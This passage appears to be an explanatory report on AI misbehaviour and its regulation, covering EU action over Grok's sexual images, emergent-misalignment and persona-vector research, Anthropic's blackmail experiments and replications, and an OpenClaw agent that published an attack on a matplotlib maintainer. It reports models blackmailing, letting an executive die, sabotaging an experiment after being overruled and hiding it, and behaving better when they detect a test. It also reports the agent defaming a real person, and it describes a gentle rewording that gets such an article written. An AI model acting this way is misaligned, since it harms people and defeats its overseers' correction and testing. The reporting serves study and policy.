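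The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, and the Commission is not known to have issued preliminary findings. Ten months is not especially slow for the Commission, which on the same day published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements in a case it had opened in April 2024. The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, according to The Paypers. British regulators and the Irish data protection authority have also opened investigations into sexualised AI images.

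### New rules or enforcement

On 8 July 2026, before the result was known, EU legislators amended the AI Act to prohibit systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed this ban. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, traces it to the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) calls the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal".

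The AI Act ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes two conditions, either of which puts a provider in breach. The first is that the provider designed the system to make such images. The second is that the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The second condition is the relevant one for a general chatbot like Grok. It also sets a sensible standard of evidence, because a single shocking screenshot does not show that an outcome is reproducible. A regulator can show that by repeating the request.

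The day after the ban took effect, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asked whether Europe needed more AI regulation or only had to enforce the rules it had. She notes that X has published three annual risk reports under the DSA without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". After studying the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, she concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports.

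Her argument is strong for Grok on X. X already had a duty to assess new features when it introduced picture editing, and the Commission had been asking about Grok for three months. The July posts had shown that Grok could publish seriously harmful material in response to ordinary users, and that X could not stop it promptly. If the Commission had insisted in September on a proper assessment of Grok, X would have had to consider picture editing before launching it. That might not have prevented the scandal, since X could have again reported that the risk was low, but it would have given the Commission a much easier case afterwards.

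The Commission's record against other companies also suggests that the existing duties have some force. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) describes how the Commission acted against the shopping site Temu for basing its risk assessment on general information about e-commerce instead of on its own service. Leaving Grok out of a risk assessment entirely looks worse, unless X can show that Grok is a separate service.

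The case for a new rule rests mainly on products other than Grok. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, point out that the DSA applies to online platforms and search engines, so it does not cover a separate app or website that undresses people in photographs. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the ban, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law". He was right about those apps, but the gap was much smaller for Grok. The ban also lets victims complain to an authority or go directly to court, and it does not depend on companies describing their own risks honestly.

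Enforcement of the new prohibition had an unpromising start. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that just before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites still accessible on 3 December. One day is too short to judge a law, but the finding supports Vergnolle's worry about adding provisions faster than authorities can apply them.

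The two laws may depend on each other more than her question suggests. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission used the DSA on the first day of the ban to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep the prohibited apps off their services. The ban makes the apps illegal, and the DSA lets the Commission press the companies through which people find them.

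Enforcing the DSA is the better answer to Grok's other abuses. Seck and Maier noted in March that the proposed ban would miss many of the pictures Grok had made, such as those of women in bikinis, and the final text still refers to "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities". The ban does not cover antisemitic posts or a written description of an attack on Will Stancil. The DSA could cover both if the content is illegal or the risk is systemic, but only if the Commission establishes that X is responsible for assessing what Grok publishes on the platform.

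## Experiments in which models turn hostile or threaten blackmail

Outsiders could not check xAI's tests of Grok, but researchers have published experiments on hostile models. The researchers choose what a model learns or reads, run it many times, and change one condition to see whether the hostility disappears. People often cite two of their findings alongside the public incidents. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it hostile on unrelated subjects, and models acting as agents in a fictional company have threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from replacing them.

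### Bad advice and hostile answers

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's makers intend.

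In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They trained separate copies of the model on each kind of answer, then tested every copy with 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the replies, counting those that showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

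The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned, which shows that the wrong answers caused the hostility, not fine-tuning in general. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder for people to spot when checking training data.

Even a badly affected model gives acceptable answers most of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Each model answered 168 questions on other subjects eight times, and 27%, 35% and 27% of the answers were misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies across questions. A short test with the wrong questions could therefore miss it.

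It is less clear how easily a company could cause emergent misalignment by accident. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six small models on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary chat, and only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of about 18%. But Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment in GPT-4o when only a quarter of the health advice it was trained on was subtly wrong. Nobody has shown that emergent misalignment caused any of the public incidents. xAI blamed Grok's instructions, not its training, and Microsoft never explained where Bing's persona came from.

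Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse once someone notices it. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed it from a model that had learned it from insecure code. Correct health advice, though unrelated to programming, worked nearly as well. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may not be so easy to repair.

### Finding a persona inside a model

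When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some traits, such as sarcasm or malice, correspond roughly to directions in this space, and moving the point in one of these directions makes the model's text show more of that trait.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) finds the direction for a trait by comparison, a method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Researchers start with a description of a trait, such as evil. They collect the model's activations from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

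v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

The result, v, is the persona vector. While the model is writing, software can add a multiple of v to the activations h:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it, without retraining. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far a model's activations already point in the direction of v.

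This method requires knowing which trait to look for. Wang and colleagues did not know what had changed in their misaligned models, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the average activity of each of its 2.1 million features before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 whose activity had increased. They then strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see which produced misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

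The most powerful of these is the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, and it is also active in jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to play a role. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the other features had more to do with sarcasm than with malice.

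These features suggest why training a model on bad car advice also affects its answers about money. The model has learned from its original training text that somebody who gives terrible advice on purpose is probably a villain or a joker. Fine-tuning on such advice makes the model more likely to act like that kind of character in other ways too.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona pattern before any harmful fine-tuning and compares it with random patterns as a control. This addresses the possible objection that the features are a symptom of misalignment that researchers only identified afterwards. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature made normal models give misaligned answers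 up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This makes it more plausible that Bing's threats drew on fiction, but only Microsoft and OpenAI could have examined that model in the same way.

The toxic persona feature might also serve as an early warning. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. A developer could check for this before releasing a chatbot, but outsiders could do so only if the developer gave them access to the model's activations.

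### The blackmail test

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. According to Willison, each model managed email for a fictional company called Summit Bridge. In the main version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It then read emails revealing that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive named Kyle was about to replace the model, and that Kyle was having an affair.

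The emails also ruled out gentler options by stating that the other decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, the researchers counted a reply as blackmail only if another model judged it to be blackmail and a separate program found the right email address and threatening words in it.

In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail 96% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, calls DeepSeek-R1's rate the lowest, but it was the lowest of the five models in Anthropic's summary chart, not necessarily of all 16. When the researchers removed the threat to the model and to its goal, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception, so the affair alone was not enough to produce blackmail.

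Blackmail did not require a conflict over goals either. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* reports that, in an earlier test, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that its replacement shared its values. But when it had other options, it strongly preferred to send polite pleas to the people in charge.

Anthropic also ran a more extreme version, in which Kyle was trapped in a dangerously hot server room and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65% and GPT-4.5 in 7%. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived".

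The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that tests could make a model look safer than it is. The evidence is weaker than that from the control runs, however, because the researchers did not assign runs to the two groups. Something else in the model's reasoning may have led it both to treat the emails as real and to write the threat.

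### Results for newer models

*From 8B to Frontier* repeated the test in 2026 with 22 models, running each condition 100 times. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had almost stopped attempting blackmail, but the newest from Google and DeepSeek had not.

| Company | Anthropic's study, 2025 | Replication, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 96% | Claude Opus 4.7: 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 80% | GPT-5.5: 0% |
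| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 95% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 95% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 79% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 99% |

A model that never attempts blackmail in 100 runs could still have a true blackmail rate of up to about 3%. The result is also weak evidence about other kinds of harm. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, never attempted blackmail but leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs. Blackmail seems to have been too complicated for it.

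In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's account of how it changed its models, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without tools. When put in charge of a company's email, the model apparently treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in such stories often do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. These findings support the concern Lazar raised after his encounter with Bing, that training a model to write politely might not carry over to its actions.

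Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious repair, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but this only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3%. Conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times the size. Stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

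heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that the problem is "now considered solved", since every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has had a perfect score. That is too generous to Haiku 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Anthropic's own safety report on Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, withheld the full results because the model had often written that it was in a test. The company did not trust the scores to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

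The same doubt applies to some of the zeros in the 2026 replication. In all 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. It may also have refused for good reasons, but the experiment cannot separate those from its recognition of the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) also tried to repeat two of the scenarios and mostly got refusals or unfinished replies. It concludes that a real test now needs harder, less well-known scenarios.

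In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for such scenarios. In one, an agent at an AI laboratory objected to an experiment, but its manager overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. Ten other models never hid any interference in 200 runs, though most sometimes interfered openly.

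Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures because they adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. Still, none of the hidden interference involved a threat, and a regulator who searched an agent's messages for hostile output would have found polite status updates.

### The comparison with talking apes

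The best-known criticism of this research comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and delighted her trainers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and discovered that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

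Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers are repeating these mistakes by relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions, failing to define what they are testing for, and describing models as if they had beliefs and desires. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it rarely mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

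The complaints about anecdotes and controls apply less to the blackmail study, which had 100 runs per model and a condition without threats. The comparison with Nim's trainers is more damaging, because the researchers gave the model a goal, a secret and only one effective way to use it, so the scenario itself prompted the blackmail. Anthropic concedes much of this, acknowledging that it "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that putting so many important facts side by side may have led the models to use them all.

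Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that some of the alarm comes from the story used in the experiment. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert and then informed it that another was better, it might waver between them, and nobody would be afraid. When the options are finishing a task and shutting down, the same wavering looks like a survival instinct. They compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster is not evidence of how the actor behaves at home.

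One reply is that the study was a stress test, and an unrealistic situation can still reveal a failure of training. Claude blackmailed Kyle without being told to, even though Anthropic had trained it not to do such things. A role-played threat can also do harm if the agent has a real email account.

The 2026 replication gives some evidence on whether the models were just following instructions. When the system prompt told the models not to jeopardise human safety, DeepSeek V4 Flash's blackmail rate fell from 95% to 10%, but DeepSeek V3.2's fell only from 94% to 73%. V3.2 was evidently not just obeying its latest instructions, although this instruction may not have covered blackmail, since a threat to somebody's marriage is not obviously a matter of "human safety". DeepSeek V4 Pro's results fit that reading, because the same instruction cut its rate of letting the executive die from 91% to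 between 10% and 13%, but its blackmail rate only from 99% to 64%.

Summerfield and colleagues do not dismiss the danger, and they praise the original work on emergent misalignment for testing carefully when the effect occurs. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that some of the criticism comes from researchers who have run such experiments. The paper accepts that the settings are unrealistic but still finds the behaviour concerning.

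Researchers have also tried to make the scenarios more realistic. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people rated 100 test conversations at 4.10 out of 5 for realism. This addresses part of the criticism, but a model trained on published descriptions of tests may still detect a test in a scenario that seems natural to people.

### What a test can show about a deployed chatbot

The overall rate of blackmail by a deployed system depends on which situations it meets and what it does in each of them. For situations s, this is

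P(blackmail) = Σ P(s) × P(blackmail | s)

Anthropic measured how often models resorted to blackmail in a few situations it had invented, and for Claude Opus 4 the rate was as high as 96%. The rate in real use also depends on how often an agent with access to private email learns that somebody with a secret is about to have it replaced, and has no other way to object. Presumably this almost never happens. Only records of real use could show how often something similar does, and in June 2025 Anthropic knew of no real case. *Good Models, Bad Choices* took this as a sign that safety training works under normal conditions. That was a fair reading at the time but became harder to defend in February 2026, when an AI agent published an attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh.

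The second factor can also vary for the same model. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), assigning GPT-4.1 the role of "principal" in the system prompt cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 11%. The 2026 replication measured 91% for the same model with different instructions. A test of a model is therefore limited evidence about a product built on it, because the product's operator may have written a very different prompt. Assessing the product requires testing it with its actual instructions and tools.

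Experiments are much better than transcripts at identifying causes. Readers of Vidhay Reddy's transcript could only guess why Gemini had turned on him. Wang and colleagues could compare the effects of good and bad advice, and Anthropic found that blackmail nearly vanished when it removed the threat of replacement. But researchers choose the conditions of an experiment, and a distressed teenager or a mob on X will create conditions that nobody thought to test.

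### Blackmail as an argument for transparency

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon brought the blackmail test into the debate over regulation, opening a June 2025 New York Times article with it. Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Amodei argued instead for a national rule requiring companies to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks.

The test is better evidence for that proposal than for a prediction that office software will soon blackmail people. Outsiders learned about Claude Opus 4's behaviour because Anthropic chose to publish it, and the company then ran the same test on its competitors' models. Without a legal duty to disclose, a company that finds similar behaviour can keep quiet, and one that publishes risks alarming headlines about its own product. Amodei had a commercial interest in his competitors facing the same duty, but this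 does not make the argument wrong.

Summerfield and colleagues worry that policymakers will act on exaggerated findings, which would also damage trust in later warnings. Their institute continues the research, though, and Robert Kirk, who works there, co-wrote the 2026 follow-up with Lynch.

A disclosure rule would have to cover a model's relevant training and whether it recognised the test, as well as its score. If Anthropic had published only a near-zero blackmail rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure would have been accurate but misleading, because the company had trained the model on similar scenarios. For Claude Haiku 4.5, readers also needed to know that the model had often recognised the test.

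## An AI agent publishes an attack on a programmer, February 2026

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer who volunteers on matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. In February 2026 he rejected some code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Within hours the agent had published an article on the open web that called him prejudiced and insecure. Its target was a real person, unlike the fictional executive whom Claude blackmailed in Anthropic's tests.

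### The rejected code and the article

People download the plotting library matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and volunteers check changes proposed by strangers. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes a surge of poor contributions written with AI. The project had responded by requiring that any new code involve a human who can show that they understand it. An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement through GitHub. Its website identified it as an AI agent, so Shambaugh closed the request, a decision he considered routine.

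In a second post, Shambaugh gave another reason. He had set the task aside to teach a beginner, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding, so they would not have accepted it from a human either.

The agent replied on GitHub with a link to its article, adding "Judge the code, not the coder." It had searched the web for personal information about Shambaugh and gone through his past contributions for material to portray him as a hypocrite. The article claimed he felt threatened by a program that could do his work, and that he had "tried to protect his little fiefdom". It also presented some invented details as facts. A second article listed what the agent had learned, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent then published an apology, but left the attack online and kept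 offering code to other projects.

The article was right that Shambaugh had closed the request because it came from an AI agent, and many readers could reasonably dislike that rule. Its claims about his motives were guesswork. His early posts call the article defamatory, but he had changed his mind by 9 March, when he spoke to an actuaries' magazine. In that interview, which Weiss published in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he said he did not think the article was libellous, because the untrue parts were not seriously damaging.

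### How an OpenClaw agent runs

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project in November 2025. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, OpenClaw initially let people operate their computers by messaging from their phones. It became very popular at the end of January, about two weeks before the attack on Shambaugh.

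OpenClaw is software that runs on the user's own computer and can use language models from different companies. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) notes that there is no central server between the user and the agent. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes OpenClaw as a set of system prompts, a connector to the user's tools and accounts, and a timer.

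Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that one of the prompts is a personality file called SOUL.md, which the model reads at the start of every session. The agent can edit this file, and the standard version invites it to with the words "This file is yours to evolve". An agent's persona can therefore change over several weeks without anyone choosing the change.

The timer lets an OpenClaw agent start work on its own, whereas an ordinary chatbot replies only when somebody writes to it. The software runs the model, supplies its files and any new messages, and carries out the commands the model writes.

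MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator later described how they had used this. They told the agent to schedule reminders for itself to look for science projects on GitHub, fix bugs, submit the fixes and answer replies. They also told it to build a website and blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer), which protected the operator's private data but not the people the agent wrote about.

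The agent already had a website and a standing instruction to write about its dealings on GitHub, so publishing the attack required no new ability or unusual step. A chatbot with the same persona might have produced the same rant, but only its user would have seen it.

### How far the agent acted alone

The account's GitHub records are the best evidence that a program was running it. Shambaugh collected them with a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had shown him. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period.

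No one person could have kept that up by hand. But the records can't show whether somebody sent the agent an instruction during the hour or two it took to produce the article. Shambaugh acknowledged in the March interview that someone could have been directing it part of the time.

The operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. Shambaugh published their account in his fourth post. They said they sent the agent messages of five to ten words, and when it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to its article, they told it to "act more professional". If this account is accurate, the operator knew that the agent was in a dispute and chose to let the agent handle it.

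The operator had a reason to play down their part, and nobody can verify their account. They did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Their apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

They also released the personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, swear when appropriate and not "stand down" when it was right. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since it contained no order to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for defeating a model's safeguards.

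The file still makes the article easier to understand. It describes a proud, combative programmer, and that character could plausibly write a furious post about a rejected contribution. xAI had blamed similar instructions, such as the one about not being afraid to offend, for Grok's posts in July 2025.

It is less clear who wrote the combative lines. Mistakes such as "Your a" suggest a human, while other lines read like a model's work. The operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" was added to the file. The agent may have added it after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but only earlier versions of the file could show whether it did.

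Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He supports the first explanation with the speed of the research, the style of the writing and the lack of further attacks, which a troll would probably have made. Against that explanation, the operator remains anonymous, and somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, although he suspects unconnected opportunists. Impersonation is also plausible, as he cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

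These odds are one careful person's judgment, and others were less convinced. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on the security expert Bruce Schneier's post *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The personality file only partly resolves this objection, since it does not include the messages the operator sent. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but noted that it would also be "trivial" to prompt one to do it.

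Shambaugh had argued that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked through their own websites. A commenter on his blog pointed out that a user could get nearly the same article without asking for a "hit piece", by asking for an emotional response to discrimination, which sounds much more innocent.

The operator's complete message log would best settle the matter. Without it, researchers could rerun the rejection with and without the combative lines, much as xAI did with Grok's instructions. But the operator had rotated between models from several providers, so they would first have to find out which model wrote the article.

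Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the operator ordered the article, because either way somebody can now produce personal attacks easily and anonymously. The distinction makes little difference to the victims, but it matters more for deciding what to do. If the operator ordered the article, this was deliberate harassment with a new tool, and punishing the operator would be a reasonable remedy. If not, people can cause such attacks through carelessness alone, and preventing them would require limits on what an agent can publish without approval.

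### From a chat window to the open web

Marvin von Hagen was using Bing's chatbot when it became hostile to him, and he could close the window. Shambaugh was not using MJ Rathbun and had no way to stop it. Its article was addressed to the public, including his future employers. He worried that a company's hiring software might find the article and repeat its accusations to someone who had never heard of the dispute.

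Grok had already published abuse about people who were not using it, but xAI was known to run Grok and could turn it off. Shambaugh had to ask the public whether anyone recognised the agent as theirs. GitHub could have removed the agent's account, but he asked it not to, so that the record would survive. A model provider could have cut off the operator's access, but the operator rotated between providers, so none of them saw everything the agent was doing.

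Shambaugh connects his experience with Anthropic's blackmail study, and the two cases are similar in that a model used information about a person who stood in its way. But MJ Rathbun made no threat. It used public information and published immediately, without first offering to keep quiet in return for anything. The episode is also only partial evidence that a hostile persona will act on its words, because the action it took was to publish more text.

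Shambaugh considers the attack effective because about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. That share is his impression, not a count, and some of those commenters may just have thought that a project should judge code on its merits. Still, the pattern suggests that readers found the article persuasive when they read it without his reply.

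Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the incident in a story that included several quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written or said. His blog blocks AI programs, so he guessed that a chatbot had been unable to open the page and had made up plausible quotations instead. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations and withdrew the story, and its reporter apologised.

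The site's error was in one way clearer than the agent's, since nobody can defend a made-up quotation as an opinion. But Ars Technica had named staff and a reputation to lose, and it responded within days. Shambaugh calls this an example of accountability working. The withdrawal also hurt him, because some readers took it to mean that the attack itself had not happened.

### Whether it was the first case

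Shambaugh called the attack "first-of-its-kind" outside a laboratory and wrote that he knew of no earlier incident in the same category. Whether it was the first depends largely on how narrowly the category is defined. Tay publicly harassed Zoë Quinn and Anita Sarkeesian in 2016, and Grok described an attack on Will Stancil in 2025 at users' request. In December 2025, agents from AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents, sent prominent programmers unwanted messages as "acts of kindness". Willison judged Shambaugh's case significantly worse because the AI Village agents had not attacked anyone's reputation to get code approved.

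None of these earlier systems is known to have researched a person who had obstructed it and then published an attack on him without being asked. If MJ Rathbun acted alone, Shambaugh's claim therefore seems right. If the operator directed the attack, it is another case of people using bots for harassment, and is new mainly in how little work it took. By Shambaugh's estimate, there is about a one in four chance that a human directed or wrote the attack.

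At least one other agent has used its own blog to complain about volunteers who excluded it, as the agent in Shambaugh's case did. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent called Tom, which wrote several posts about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it. In one it complained of being "interrogated about whether I was real enough".

Two cases cannot show how common this is. On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on social media whether anybody was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. He expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common. The shortage of known examples might mean that such attacks are rare, or that nobody has been recording them.

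### Operator, model maker, tool author and host

Shambaugh is not known to have sued anyone. Somebody with a stronger libel claim would first have to decide whom to sue.

The operator is the most obvious person to hold liable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses the attack to test a theory of liability for agents, under which the operator's responsibility depends on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. The instruction "You respond, dont ask me" would count against the operator on autonomy, and the six days of further activity would count against them on warning signs. In California, the operator could not avoid liability merely by blaming the agent, because a state law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from offering its autonomy as a complete defence.

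The difficulty is finding the operator. Shambaugh told Weiss that he would have to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then Google, and perhaps continue from there. Hardly any lawyer would recommend doing this over an article whose harm to him was mainly lost time and worry.

A claimant might prefer to sue the company whose model wrote the text, since it is easier to find and can afford to pay. Yao argues that a developer or deployer may bear the main responsibility if its system allowed an agent to publish damaging claims without review. He proposes requiring agents to ask for confirmation before publishing such claims, and requiring the developer or deployer to keep secure logs. If the logs were missing, a court could draw conclusions against whoever controlled them.

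This works well for an agent that a company runs on its own servers, but much less well for OpenClaw. The company that made the model did not give it a blog or permission to post without approval. The logs were on the operator's machine, so the presumption would count against the operator, whom nobody can identify.

A stricter model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would treat the developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers, except where somebody else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties. If a court held a model maker partly responsible, the victim could collect full damages from it without finding the operator. But the company might then have to pay for harm caused partly by a personality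 file it had never seen and a publishing tool it had not built.

Steinberger's program, OpenClaw, is a more natural target for complaints about design, since it lets an agent act on a timer and rewrite its own personality. But he gives it away, and operators decide what to connect it to. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a paper on failures of AI agents, reports that legal scholars have suggested applying product liability and the law of unjust enrichment. An unjust enrichment claim would make companies give up profits gained unfairly at others' expense, so it would recover little from the developer of a free program. The paper also notes that no established legal doctrine covers the failures of autonomous agents.

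Section 230 would probably protect GitHub, which hosted the article but wrote none of it. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the reason for such immunity, protecting human expression, is weaker when the speakers are agents. The paper also warns that an agent may pick up harmful strategies from thousands of others on a network such as Moltbook, so that no single person's choices explain what it did. MJ Rathbun had spent time on Moltbook, but nobody has shown that this led to the attack.

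### Lawsuits or new rules

The question of who pays when an AI agent causes harm became more pressing in the autumn, when the Trump administration argued for relying on liability. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, say existing liability law works better than new rules.

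There is a good argument for this. Few legislators in 2025 would have thought to write a rule about agents that publish blog posts about programmers, whereas a court can consider a harm that nobody foresaw. But a claimant needs a defendant he can find and a loss large enough to justify the expense of suing, and Shambaugh had neither. The threat of a lawsuit will do little to restrain an operator who expects to stay anonymous.

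Lawyers also doubt that existing law covers such agents. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no human intended what the agent did. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Libel law seems more likely to apply, because letting an agent publish articles about named people without reading them might well count as negligence.

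As well as relying on lawsuits, the administration has given AI companies direct instructions. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told them to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. By December it had also given developers of the most advanced models until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

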